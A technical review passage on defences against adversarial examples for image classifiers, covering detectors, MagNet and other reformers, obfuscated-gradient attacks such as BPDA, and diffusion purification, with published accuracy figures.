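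The study tested each detector against up to three types of attacker (oblivious, grey-box and white-box), all using targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The grey-box attacker trained a copy of the defence on separate data, and the white-box attacker needed a new loss function for each detector.

Finding the new loss function was the hard part. For a detector that is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial":

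$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the extra class} \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ gives the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. The extra class scores highest if $Z_D$ is positive, and one of the ordinary classes does if it is negative. Any image that $G$ puts in the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the attacker can run the usual attack on $G$.

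The table gives the results for six of the ten. The last column compares the average $L_2$ distortion a white-box attacker needed without and with the detector.

| Detector | Against an oblivious attacker | Distortion without and with the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught on MNIST | 2.05 and 2.26 (MNIST) |
| Separate network that looks at the image | 98% caught on MNIST | 2.05 and 2.31 (MNIST) |
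| Metzen and colleagues' branch network | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms, on CIFAR-10 | 0.169 and 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Kernel density: are the image's internal features close to those of training images in the same class? | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 and 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout: does the output change when parts of the network are switched off at random? | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 and 3.68 (MNIST) |
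| Blurring the image before classification | 80% of low-confidence examples no longer fool the classifier | No increase |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the oblivious attacker. The designers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, for instance, and it caught 99% of simple attacks before they tried the stronger one. White-box attacks beat all ten detectors. Hiding the parameters from the attacker did not help much. The grey-box attack on the retrained classifier succeeded 98% of the time, as often as on an undefended network, and needed only 4% more distortion.

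Two of the failures count against the idea that adversarial examples look unnatural in some general way. A detector based on principal components worked on MNIST because the borders of MNIST images are almost always black and attacks tend to put faint grey there. It found no difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and an attacker can evade it on MNIST by leaving the border alone. The kernel density detector is the closest of the ten to MagNet in approach, since it also measures closeness to natural data. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. However, it measures closeness using the classifier's own features, which the attack manipulates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an autoencoder that works on pixels.

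Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the one based on dropout did best, and they call it the only one they had not completely broken. Their first white-box attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then attacked many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had greatly overstated the detector's strength. On CIFAR-10 the second attack needed about five times the usual distortion, but the changes were still invisible.

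Carlini and Wagner also recommend that designers report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural images. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a detector with 60% accuracy is useful if it never raises a false alarm but may be useless if most of its errors are false alarms.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

These results leave open whether a better detector would succeed. A detector only has to flag an abnormal input, without finding its correct label, but Tramèr proved that this advantage over classification is limited. Given any detector that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon$, one can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

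"Detector" here means the whole system, which outputs either a label or a rejection, and "robust" has Tramèr's strict meaning: no wrong label within $\epsilon$ of the natural image, and no rejection of the natural image itself. The new classifier handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives that image.
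3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, take a natural image $x$ on which the detector is robust, and suppose the attacker has moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 is bound to find something, since $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search might find a different image $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, though,

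$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for its label to be correct. Step 3 is only ever needed for images on which the detector was not robust to begin with.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because for a neural network step 2 is an intractable search through a space with thousands of dimensions. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A detector that is far better than the best classifiers are at half the distance would therefore be a surprising breakthrough, and deserves as much scepticism as a classifier that improved as much.

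The comparison gives a quick test of published claims. Tramèr calculated a lower bound on the robust accuracy each detector implied by subtracting its false-positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and its ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary error, missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of natural images, all at an $L_2$ distance of 4. That implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier then known had 10%. In the 2022 version of the paper, 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, and most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

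MagNet is not on that list. Its best CIFAR-10 result, against the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.05$, would imply a classifier with about 87% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.025. The best classifier Tramèr cites reached about 79% at the smaller distance of 0.016. Meng and Chen claimed this result only for attacks that ignore the defence, and the comparison is a good reason not to assume it holds for attacks that take the defence into account.

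Passing the test proves little, because one of the two detectors that passed was The Odds are Odd, whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to zero.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. This also requires an impractical search, and the detector rejects natural images on which the classifier wasn't robust. Systems with mathematically proven robustness closely fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

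The theorem treats the system as a single function, so it applies equally to a classifier protected by one detector or by ten. Tramèr notes that it also extends to systems that make random choices. It requires a proper distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto the image, where people usually measure the size of the patch by the number of pixels it covers.

### False alarms from JPEG compression

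A detector must also avoid flagging ordinary images, which vary more than a validation set might suggest. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They generated 1,002 fake faces and altered them so that programs for spotting fakes would classify them as real. They then tried to detect the alterations, but JPEG compression, which most photographs online have gone through, interfered with each method they tried.

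Their first method cropped each image in three ways and recorded how much the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers moved. A model trained on those movements separated altered fakes from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the images from a public competition, however, the false-positive rate rose steeply with compression:

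| Estimated JPEG quality | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 90 or above | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
| 70 to 79 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 87.2% |

The files came without processing records, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate the quality from the blocky patterns that JPEG leaves behind. A small controlled test supports the same conclusion. When they recompressed 20 real photographs, the classifiers' outputs changed in nearly the same pattern as they did for attacked images.

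The second method measured how far an image's internal features lay from the average for real or fake images, which is close to MagNet's idea of distance from natural data. Recompressed real photographs were further from the average than attacked images were. At quality 80, the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.18 with one classifier and 0.07 with another, so the score usually ranked them the wrong way round. A version that combined five network layers was perfect on a pilot with 100 images of each type, but it caught none of the attacked images in the full test set.

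The third method resembles MagNet's second detector, but it uses a simple smoothing filter instead of an autoencoder and compares a classifier's logit before and after filtering. Saturation was a problem here too. In one classifier, filtering changed the logit by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones, but converting to probabilities and back reduced the 31 to 0.30. Using the raw logits of the classifier that worked best, the method had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.98 on uncompressed images, depending on the type of fake. After compression at quality 80, this dropped to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 the method was no better than guessing on face swaps.

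Compression can therefore make a clean image look like an attack or hide a real one. A defender could add compressed images to the validation set and raise the threshold until the false alarms stopped, but the higher threshold would also let more attacks through. Meng and Chen set and tested MagNet's thresholds on images from the same two datasets, so their false-positive rates may not hold for recompressed photographs.

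### MagNet as a baseline, and a detector with a proof

Researchers still use MagNet as a baseline. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compared it with their own detector on CIFAR-10. MagNet correctly classified 81% of images as clean or attacked when the attack was projected gradient descent, a close relative of the iterated gradient-sign method. Its accuracy was 56.7% on the Carlini-Wagner attack and 44.7% on the fast gradient sign method. The new detector's accuracy was between 97% and 98% on all three.

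Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts only whether a system flagged an image and ignores the small changes that MagNet leaves to its reformer to repair. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For attacks that paste a patch onto the image, MagNet has an accuracy of 57.3% but an F1 score of 0.03, which means that it flagged almost none of them. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that F1 score would cap its accuracy at about 51%. The accuracy and F1 score may come from tests with different mixes of images. Even so, MagNet's F1 score was 0.02 or lower on all six attacks against a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, so its detectors did not work in that setting without further work.

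Kaul and colleagues' detector, like MagNet's second one, compares two views of the same image. One view is the classifier's internal features. The other comes from rounding every pixel to a nearby prime number, with a secret bit for each pixel that decides whether to round down or up. For example, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it turns into 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in each view and compares the two neighbourhoods using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which works even when the groups lie in different spaces because it compares the spacing of points within each group. The typical distance should differ between clean and attacked images.

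The proof has three steps:

1. For a clean image, the squared distance between the two neighbourhoods is, with high probability, below a certain upper bound.
2. For an attacked image, it is above a lower bound, which depends on how unevenly the neighbours are spread in the classifier's features and how widely they are spread in the rounded view.
3. If the two ranges are separated by a margin $\tau$ greater than zero, and the detector estimates the distance to within $\tau/3$, a threshold halfway between the ranges makes few errors.

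The result depends on the margin being positive, which the theorem does not guarantee. It defines $\tau$ as the largest of three numbers, one of which is zero. The lower bound in step 2 also drops to zero if the neighbours are spread too widely in the rounded view or too evenly in the features. An attacker could search for images where this happens. The proof therefore gives conditions under which detection works, but does not show that every adversarial example within some distance of a natural image meets them. By Tramèr's argument, a guarantee of that sort at close to 97% would imply that a remarkably robust classifier exists.

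Kaul and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory relies on an assumption about how the classifier's features respond to small changes, and it covers only an image's nearest neighbours. The working detector also compares images with the overall layout of the data, and it feeds six measurements to a trained classifier instead of applying the single threshold in the proof. Gaussian blur, which distorts both views in similar ways, reduced the detector's accuracy to 85.7%.

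They also tested attacks designed to make the two views agree, and accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. They describe these attacks as white-box, but the attacker did not know the secret rounding bits, so the test is grey-box in the sense used here. It is unknown how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew the bits.

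## Reformers: repairing an input before it is classified

A detector that catches an attack still leaves the user without a label. A reformer tries to provide one by repairing the image. Meng and Chen make two demands of an ideal reformer:

1. It should not change how the classifier labels natural images.
2. It should change adversarial images enough to bring them close to natural ones.

A reformer must preserve natural images and remove the effect of an attack, without knowing which images someone has attacked. Meeting only one of these demands is easy. A reformer that copied its input would never spoil a natural image but would repair nothing, and one that replaced every image with the same photograph would remove every attack but make the classifier useless. A system with a reformer and no detector never rejects an input, so its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it labels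 correctly.

### Added noise and autoencoders

The simplest reformer adds random noise to each pixel and clips the result to the valid range:

$$r(x) = \text{clip}(x + \sigma y), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also shows why adding random noise is a weak defence. If 784 pixels all have weights of magnitude $m$, an attack that shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the sum by $78.4m$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes some terms up and others down, so it typically moves the sum by only $0.1 \times m \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8m$. To match the attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.8, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Real networks aren't linear, but the example suggests that modest noise will mainly help with images that the attack has moved only just past a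 class boundary.

Meng and Chen object that adding noise changes natural and adversarial images indiscriminately. They instead use an autoencoder, as in their detectors, but pass its output to the classifier. The autoencoder should leave natural images almost unchanged and make other images look more like natural ones. The classifier needs no retraining.

An idealised case shows why this should work better. Suppose natural images lie on a flat $k$-dimensional surface in an $n$-dimensional space, and the autoencoder moves each image to the nearest point on that surface. It then leaves natural images unchanged and removes the part of an attacker's change that is perpendicular to the surface, keeping only the part along it. If the change is in a random direction, the part that remains is typically $\sqrt{k/n}$ times as long as the original, or about 11% for $k = 10$ and $n = 784$.

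MagNet's reformers are far from this ideal. The MNIST reformer compresses 784 pixels into 588 numbers, and by the same formula a surface with 588 dimensions would preserve 87% of a random change. The CIFAR-10 reformer has no bottleneck. Any repairs they make must therefore depend mainly on what they learned in training.

### The manifold assumption

MagNet's reformer, like its detectors, relies on two assumptions about the data. Meng and Chen assume that natural images, meaning those the data-generating process produces with non-negligible probability, form a manifold of much lower dimension than the space of all images. They also assume that adversarial examples lie off this manifold with high probability. The second assumption is true by definition, because they don't count natural images as adversarial, but experiments can test whether the images that attacks produce lie off the manifold.

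A reformer works only if the natural image nearest to the attacked one belongs to the right class, the classifier labels that image correctly, and the reformer can find it.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks leave the manifold by measuring how probable the attacked images were. They trained PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to any image, on natural CIFAR-10 images. They attacked a separate classifier, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacked images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than natural ones. The difference was larger for the gradient-sign attacks than for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

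Random noise also made images improbable, but it didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy in the same way. Being off the manifold is therefore not enough to cause a mistake, and the direction of the change also matters. The result also counts against the noise reformer, because it moves natural images away from the region a reformer is supposed to return them to.

A probability from a trained network is only an estimate, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For each attacked image, they searched for the settings that produced the closest legitimate letter. That letter was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved away from the manifold at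 nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

This is close to the ideal case for a reformer, but the test was easier than actual reforming. The search kept the letter and font fixed at their true values, while a real reformer isn't given the letter and might turn an attacked E into an F. The EMNIST approximation was centred on the original image, which a reformer doesn't have. The attacker also had no reason to keep the images near the manifold, since there was no reformer to get past.

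### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They turned each image into a short list of numbers $z$ with an encoder, and searched for a small change $\zeta$ to that list that would make the classifier fail on the decoded image:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; J\big(\text{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

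Here $J$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$. They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class to keep the search from producing images of another class. The search found adversarial examples on all four datasets, though they were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The changes made visual sense. For example, an 8 lost its tail, and a pullover lost its collar.

Even a perfect reformer would leave on-manifold adversarial examples unchanged, because they are already natural images. Stutz and colleagues argue that these examples are ordinary classification errors. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the on-manifold attack's success rate fell along with the ordinary error rate. The robustness of normally trained classifiers to ordinary adversarial examples hardly changed. On-manifold examples therefore require a better classifier, and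 a reformer can help only with other adversarial examples.

### APE-GAN's repairs

The evidence on whether a trained reformer finds the right natural image is less encouraging. APE-GAN is a reformer built from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. APE-GAN's generator takes an attacked image and learns to return a clean-looking version. Its designers trained it on fast-gradient-sign examples but claimed that it resisted many other attacks.

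Carlini and Wagner treated the generator and classifier as one network and ran their usual attack on it. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

They also measured how far the images lay from the originals before and after repair. The attacked images were 4.3 away on average, and the repaired images were 5.8 away. The reformer had made the images worse, and faint lines that the attack had introduced became more visible. (Both distances are larger than the average distortions Carlini and Wagner report elsewhere in the paper, and they don't explain the difference, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute values.)

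This could not happen in the idealised case above, because moving an image to the nearest point on a flat surface never takes it further from an original on that surface. But a trained generator is reliable only on inputs like those in its training data, and an attacker with its gradients can look for inputs on which it performs badly. Meng and Chen's reformer has the same weakness. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with full knowledge of the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded.

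### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

These attacks were easy because each reformer was a single network, so attackers could compute gradients directly through it. Other designs use the generative model within a longer procedure.

PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a fixed distance $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input. An exact search is intractable, so Song and colleagues go through the image one value at a time. At each step, PixelCNN uses the preceding values to predict how likely each of the 256 possible intensities is, and PixelDefend picks the most likely one within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the current value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the algorithm as written runs the network 3,072 times. $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ has to be large enough to remove the attack, but not so large that the repair could change what the picture shows.

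Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. They described the attacks as white-box, but the attacks were oblivious because they did not account for PixelDefend.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the image altogether. They trained a generator $G$ to turn short lists of random numbers into natural-looking images. To repair an image $x$, the system does the following:

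1. Pick ten random starting points $z$.
2. From each one, take 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
3. Keep the $z$ that gives the closest match, and send $G(z)$ to the classifier.

Defense-GAN passes the classifier only images that its generator can produce. On MNIST, it kept accuracy between 92% and 99%, depending on the classifier, against a Carlini-Wagner attack with full knowledge of the defence, while MagNet kept between 2% and 4%. Samangouei and colleagues credited the 200-step gradient descent that finds each generated image, since an attacker would have to send gradients back through every step.

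The attack seems to have been weaker than it should have been. It ran for only 100 steps and left two of the four undefended MNIST classifiers more than 12% accurate, although an attack with no limit on distortion should bring any classifier's accuracy close to zero. Samangouei and colleagues also found that running Defense-GAN for too many descent steps made it less accurate on attacked images, because the generator began to reproduce some of the adversarial change, so the generator could evidently produce images that were still adversarial.

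### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained why these defences had looked so strong. Of the nine defences they examined from one machine-learning conference, seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Their attacks beat six of the seven completely and one partially. They also described three ways a defence can make gradients useless, and how an attacker can get around each.

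**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the image forward through the real reformer $g$, but computes the gradient as if $g$ had returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Meng and Chen's first requirement is that a reformer have this property on natural images, so a reformer that meets it also gives the attacker a usable gradient.

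**Stochastic gradients** come from random steps in a defence. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it to a fixed size, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers said that attacking a larger set of combinations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues succeeded every time by sampling from the combinations at each step instead of trying them all.

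**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. If each of PixelDefend's 3,072 steps shrank the gradient by 1%, about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of it would remain, while 1% growth per step would multiply it by about $2 \times 10^{13}$. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the chain by using BPDA, or search directly over images that the reformer would leave unchanged.

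The table gives the results for defences that change the image before classification. The distortion limits and datasets differ, so only the two accuracy figures within a row are comparable.

| Reformer | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching the image together from pieces of clean images, and similar transformations (ImageNet) | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
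| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | 92% to 99% | 55% |

PixelDefend also did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust to the new attack, although Song and colleagues had expected the two defences to reinforce each other.

Defense-GAN was the hardest to break because its search over $z$ is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ for images $G(z)$ that were close to the original and fooled the classifier. They found one every time, with an average distortion only 1.46 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them all. In practice, Defense-GAN returned slightly different images, which the classifier often labelled correctly. An attack using BPDA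 then succeeded 45% of the time.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later revised in 2019, finished the job. They looked for an image $G(z)$ that would still fool the classifier after small random shifts, so that the imperfect search no longer rescued it:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\Big(G(z) + \frac{\sigma\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

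Here $C$ is the classifier, $\tau$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. The attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or to 5% with the settings its designers recommended. The $L_2$ distortion limit of 4.0 is generous, since Athalye and colleagues needed an average of only 1.45 to fool an undefended classifier.

Jalal and colleagues also considered a version that rejects any image too far from what the generator can produce, so it acts as both a detector and a reformer. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger attack that searches for two similar generated images with different labels. The distance check doesn't stop this attack because both images come from the generator and so pass. The result is a worst case, since the attacker can choose both images and doesn't have to start from a real photograph.

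The same search proved more useful in training. Jalal and colleagues generated pairs of similar images that the classifier labelled differently, and trained the classifier to treat them alike, alongside ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 1.5 rose from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%. The generator no longer repairs inputs when the system is in use, so an attacker has no repair step to exploit.

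### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models soon produced better images than GANs, and researchers tried them as reformers, by then usually called purifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It uses a model already trained on natural images and works as follows:

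1. Choose a noise level, given by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A lower $\alpha$ means more noise.
2. Shrink the input $x_a$ slightly and add random noise $\eta$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

3. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates which direction would make the image more probable at that noise level. The system moves the image a little in that direction and adds a small amount of fresh noise.
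4. Give the final image to the classifier.

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's change, and the denoiser then reconstructs the fine detail using what it has learned about natural images. This method adds a repair stage to the noise reformer. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But noise also destroys image content, so they look for a level high enough to hide the attack and low enough to preserve the object.

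A rough calculation suggests that no noise level does both completely. Suppose an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. The change has an $L_2$ length of about 3.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use. With $\alpha = 0.9$, step 2 shrinks it to 3.3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 in every direction. The clean and attacked images are still about ten standard deviations apart along the line between them. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.08, which leaves the image at 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. At usable noise levels, the purifier therefore depends on the denoiser treating the rest of the attack as noise, and an attacker can look for changes that the denoiser keeps.

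Nie and colleagues also prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise level. This limits the damage that purification can do to an image, but the bound is lowest when the system does nothing, so it doesn't prove that purification removes an attack.

### Re-evaluating DiffPure

DiffPure uses a long chain of steps and random noise, so its gradients can vanish or explode, and can be stochastic. Backpropagating through DiffPure also takes a lot of memory, because the ordinary method stores every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) names these as the reasons earlier attacks failed on diffusion purifiers, and presents an attack built to overcome them.

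Designers of some earlier purifiers had tested them only with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues tested their purifier, DiffPure, by computing gradients through all of it. They used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and so avoids storing the steps. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, they reported that DiffPure was up to 5.44 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the adversarially trained classifiers they compared it with.

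Later figures reverse DiffPure's lead of up to 5.44 points. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) used a test procedure that Lee and Kim proposed in 2023. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 200 gradient steps and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84%, about 16.5 points below the 63.38% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size.

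One possible cause is the gradient itself. Nie and colleagues say that the adjoint method closely matches the true gradient if the numerical error in solving the equations is small, and an attack with inaccurate gradients will make a defence look stronger. The reversal is nevertheless limited to one kind of test:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ up to 0.5 | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ up to 4/255 |
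| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best adversarial training listed | 63.38% | 78.80% | 34.96% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 79.45% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | 55.82% | 83.59% | 42.15% |

DiffPure does slightly better than adversarial training in the other two columns, and Lee and Kim's purifier does better still. However, the attack on the purifiers took only 20 steps on ImageNet, a tenth of the number used on CIFAR-10, so the purifiers' ImageNet figures are the most likely to fall under a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack instead, because those classifiers had trained on attacks similar to the one used on the purifiers.

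Purifiers also have an advantage that the table doesn't cover. They are trained without any attacks, whereas adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist particular ones. Nie and colleagues reported gains of up to 36 points over adversarial training on kinds of attack that the classifiers had not been trained against. Those gains come from the original tests and may be too high for the same reason as the other figures.

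### Purifiers and autoencoders since 2025

Work on diffusion purifiers has continued despite the lower figures. *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise to make purification more effective. DDAD uses a simpler denoiser on batches of images it flags as suspicious, partly because diffusion models are slow and may estimate the probability of natural images poorly.

Zhang and colleagues note that putting a denoiser in front of a classifier and applying randomised smoothing to the pair can also give a proof of robustness that doesn't depend on how good the attacks are. The denoiser makes smoothing practical with a classifier that wasn't trained on noise.

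Researchers are still proposing plain autoencoder reformers too. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects, and tested it on 999 photographs of vehicles. Their main metric was mean average precision, which measures the accuracy of the labels and boxes on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack lowered it from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. When a box had to match the true one closely to count, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because it blurred fine detail.

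The attack was also much weaker than the ones that broke MagNet. It added Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern that resembles natural texture, and used no gradients from YOLOv5 or the autoencoder. Song, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks or attackers who knew about the autoencoder. They also do not report how well YOLOv5 works on unattacked photographs that have passed through the autoencoder, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder meets the first demand on a reformer.

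## MagNet against an attacker who does not know of the defence

MagNet joins its detectors and reformer into one system, which needs to see only the classifier's final output. An image $x$ goes through these steps:

1. Each detector gives $x$ a score, which is either the reconstruction error or the divergence between the classifier's two outputs.
2. If any score exceeds its threshold, MagNet rejects $x$ and gives no label.
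3. Otherwise the reformer redraws $x$ as $r(x)$, and the classifier labels $r(x)$.

Write $s_i$ for the score of detector $i$ and $t_i$ for its threshold. An attacked image $x'$ with true label $y$ beats the system only if

$$s_i(x') \le t_i \ \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_j F(r(x'))_j \neq y$$

The image has to look natural to every detector and still fool the classifier after the reformer has redrawn it.

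Meng and Chen give two reasons why classifiers mislabel adversarial images. Some images lie so far from natural ones that no label fits, but an ordinary classifier has to choose one anyway. Others lie close to natural images, where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet's detectors are meant to reject the distant images, and its reformer is meant to move the nearby ones towards natural images. The defence is named after a magnet, which attracts nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones. In their conference slides, Meng and Chen add that the attacker faces a trade-off, because larger distortions transfer better to other systems but are more noticeable.

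### Ten attacks on the bare classifier

Meng and Chen built one version of MagNet for each dataset. The MNIST version had two reconstruction-error detectors, each allowed to reject 0.1% of natural validation images. The CIFAR-10 version had one reconstruction-error detector, using the $L_1$ norm, and two divergence detectors at temperatures 10 and 40, with rejection limits of 0.5% and 1%. The autoencoders were small, with at most three filters in each layer, and Meng and Chen tuned them only until they worked. Accuracy on natural images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

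They then ran four published attack methods against the classifier alone, in ten settings per dataset, and passed the resulting adversarial examples to MagNet. All the attacks were untargeted, because untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. The table shows some of the results, including the worst. A rejected example counts as a success for MagNet.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
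| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 19.1% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated gradient, $L_2$ up to 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated gradient, $L_2$ up to 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.0% | 93.7% |
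| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet scored above 99% on the other seven MNIST attacks. On CIFAR-10 it scored above 90% on six of the ten.

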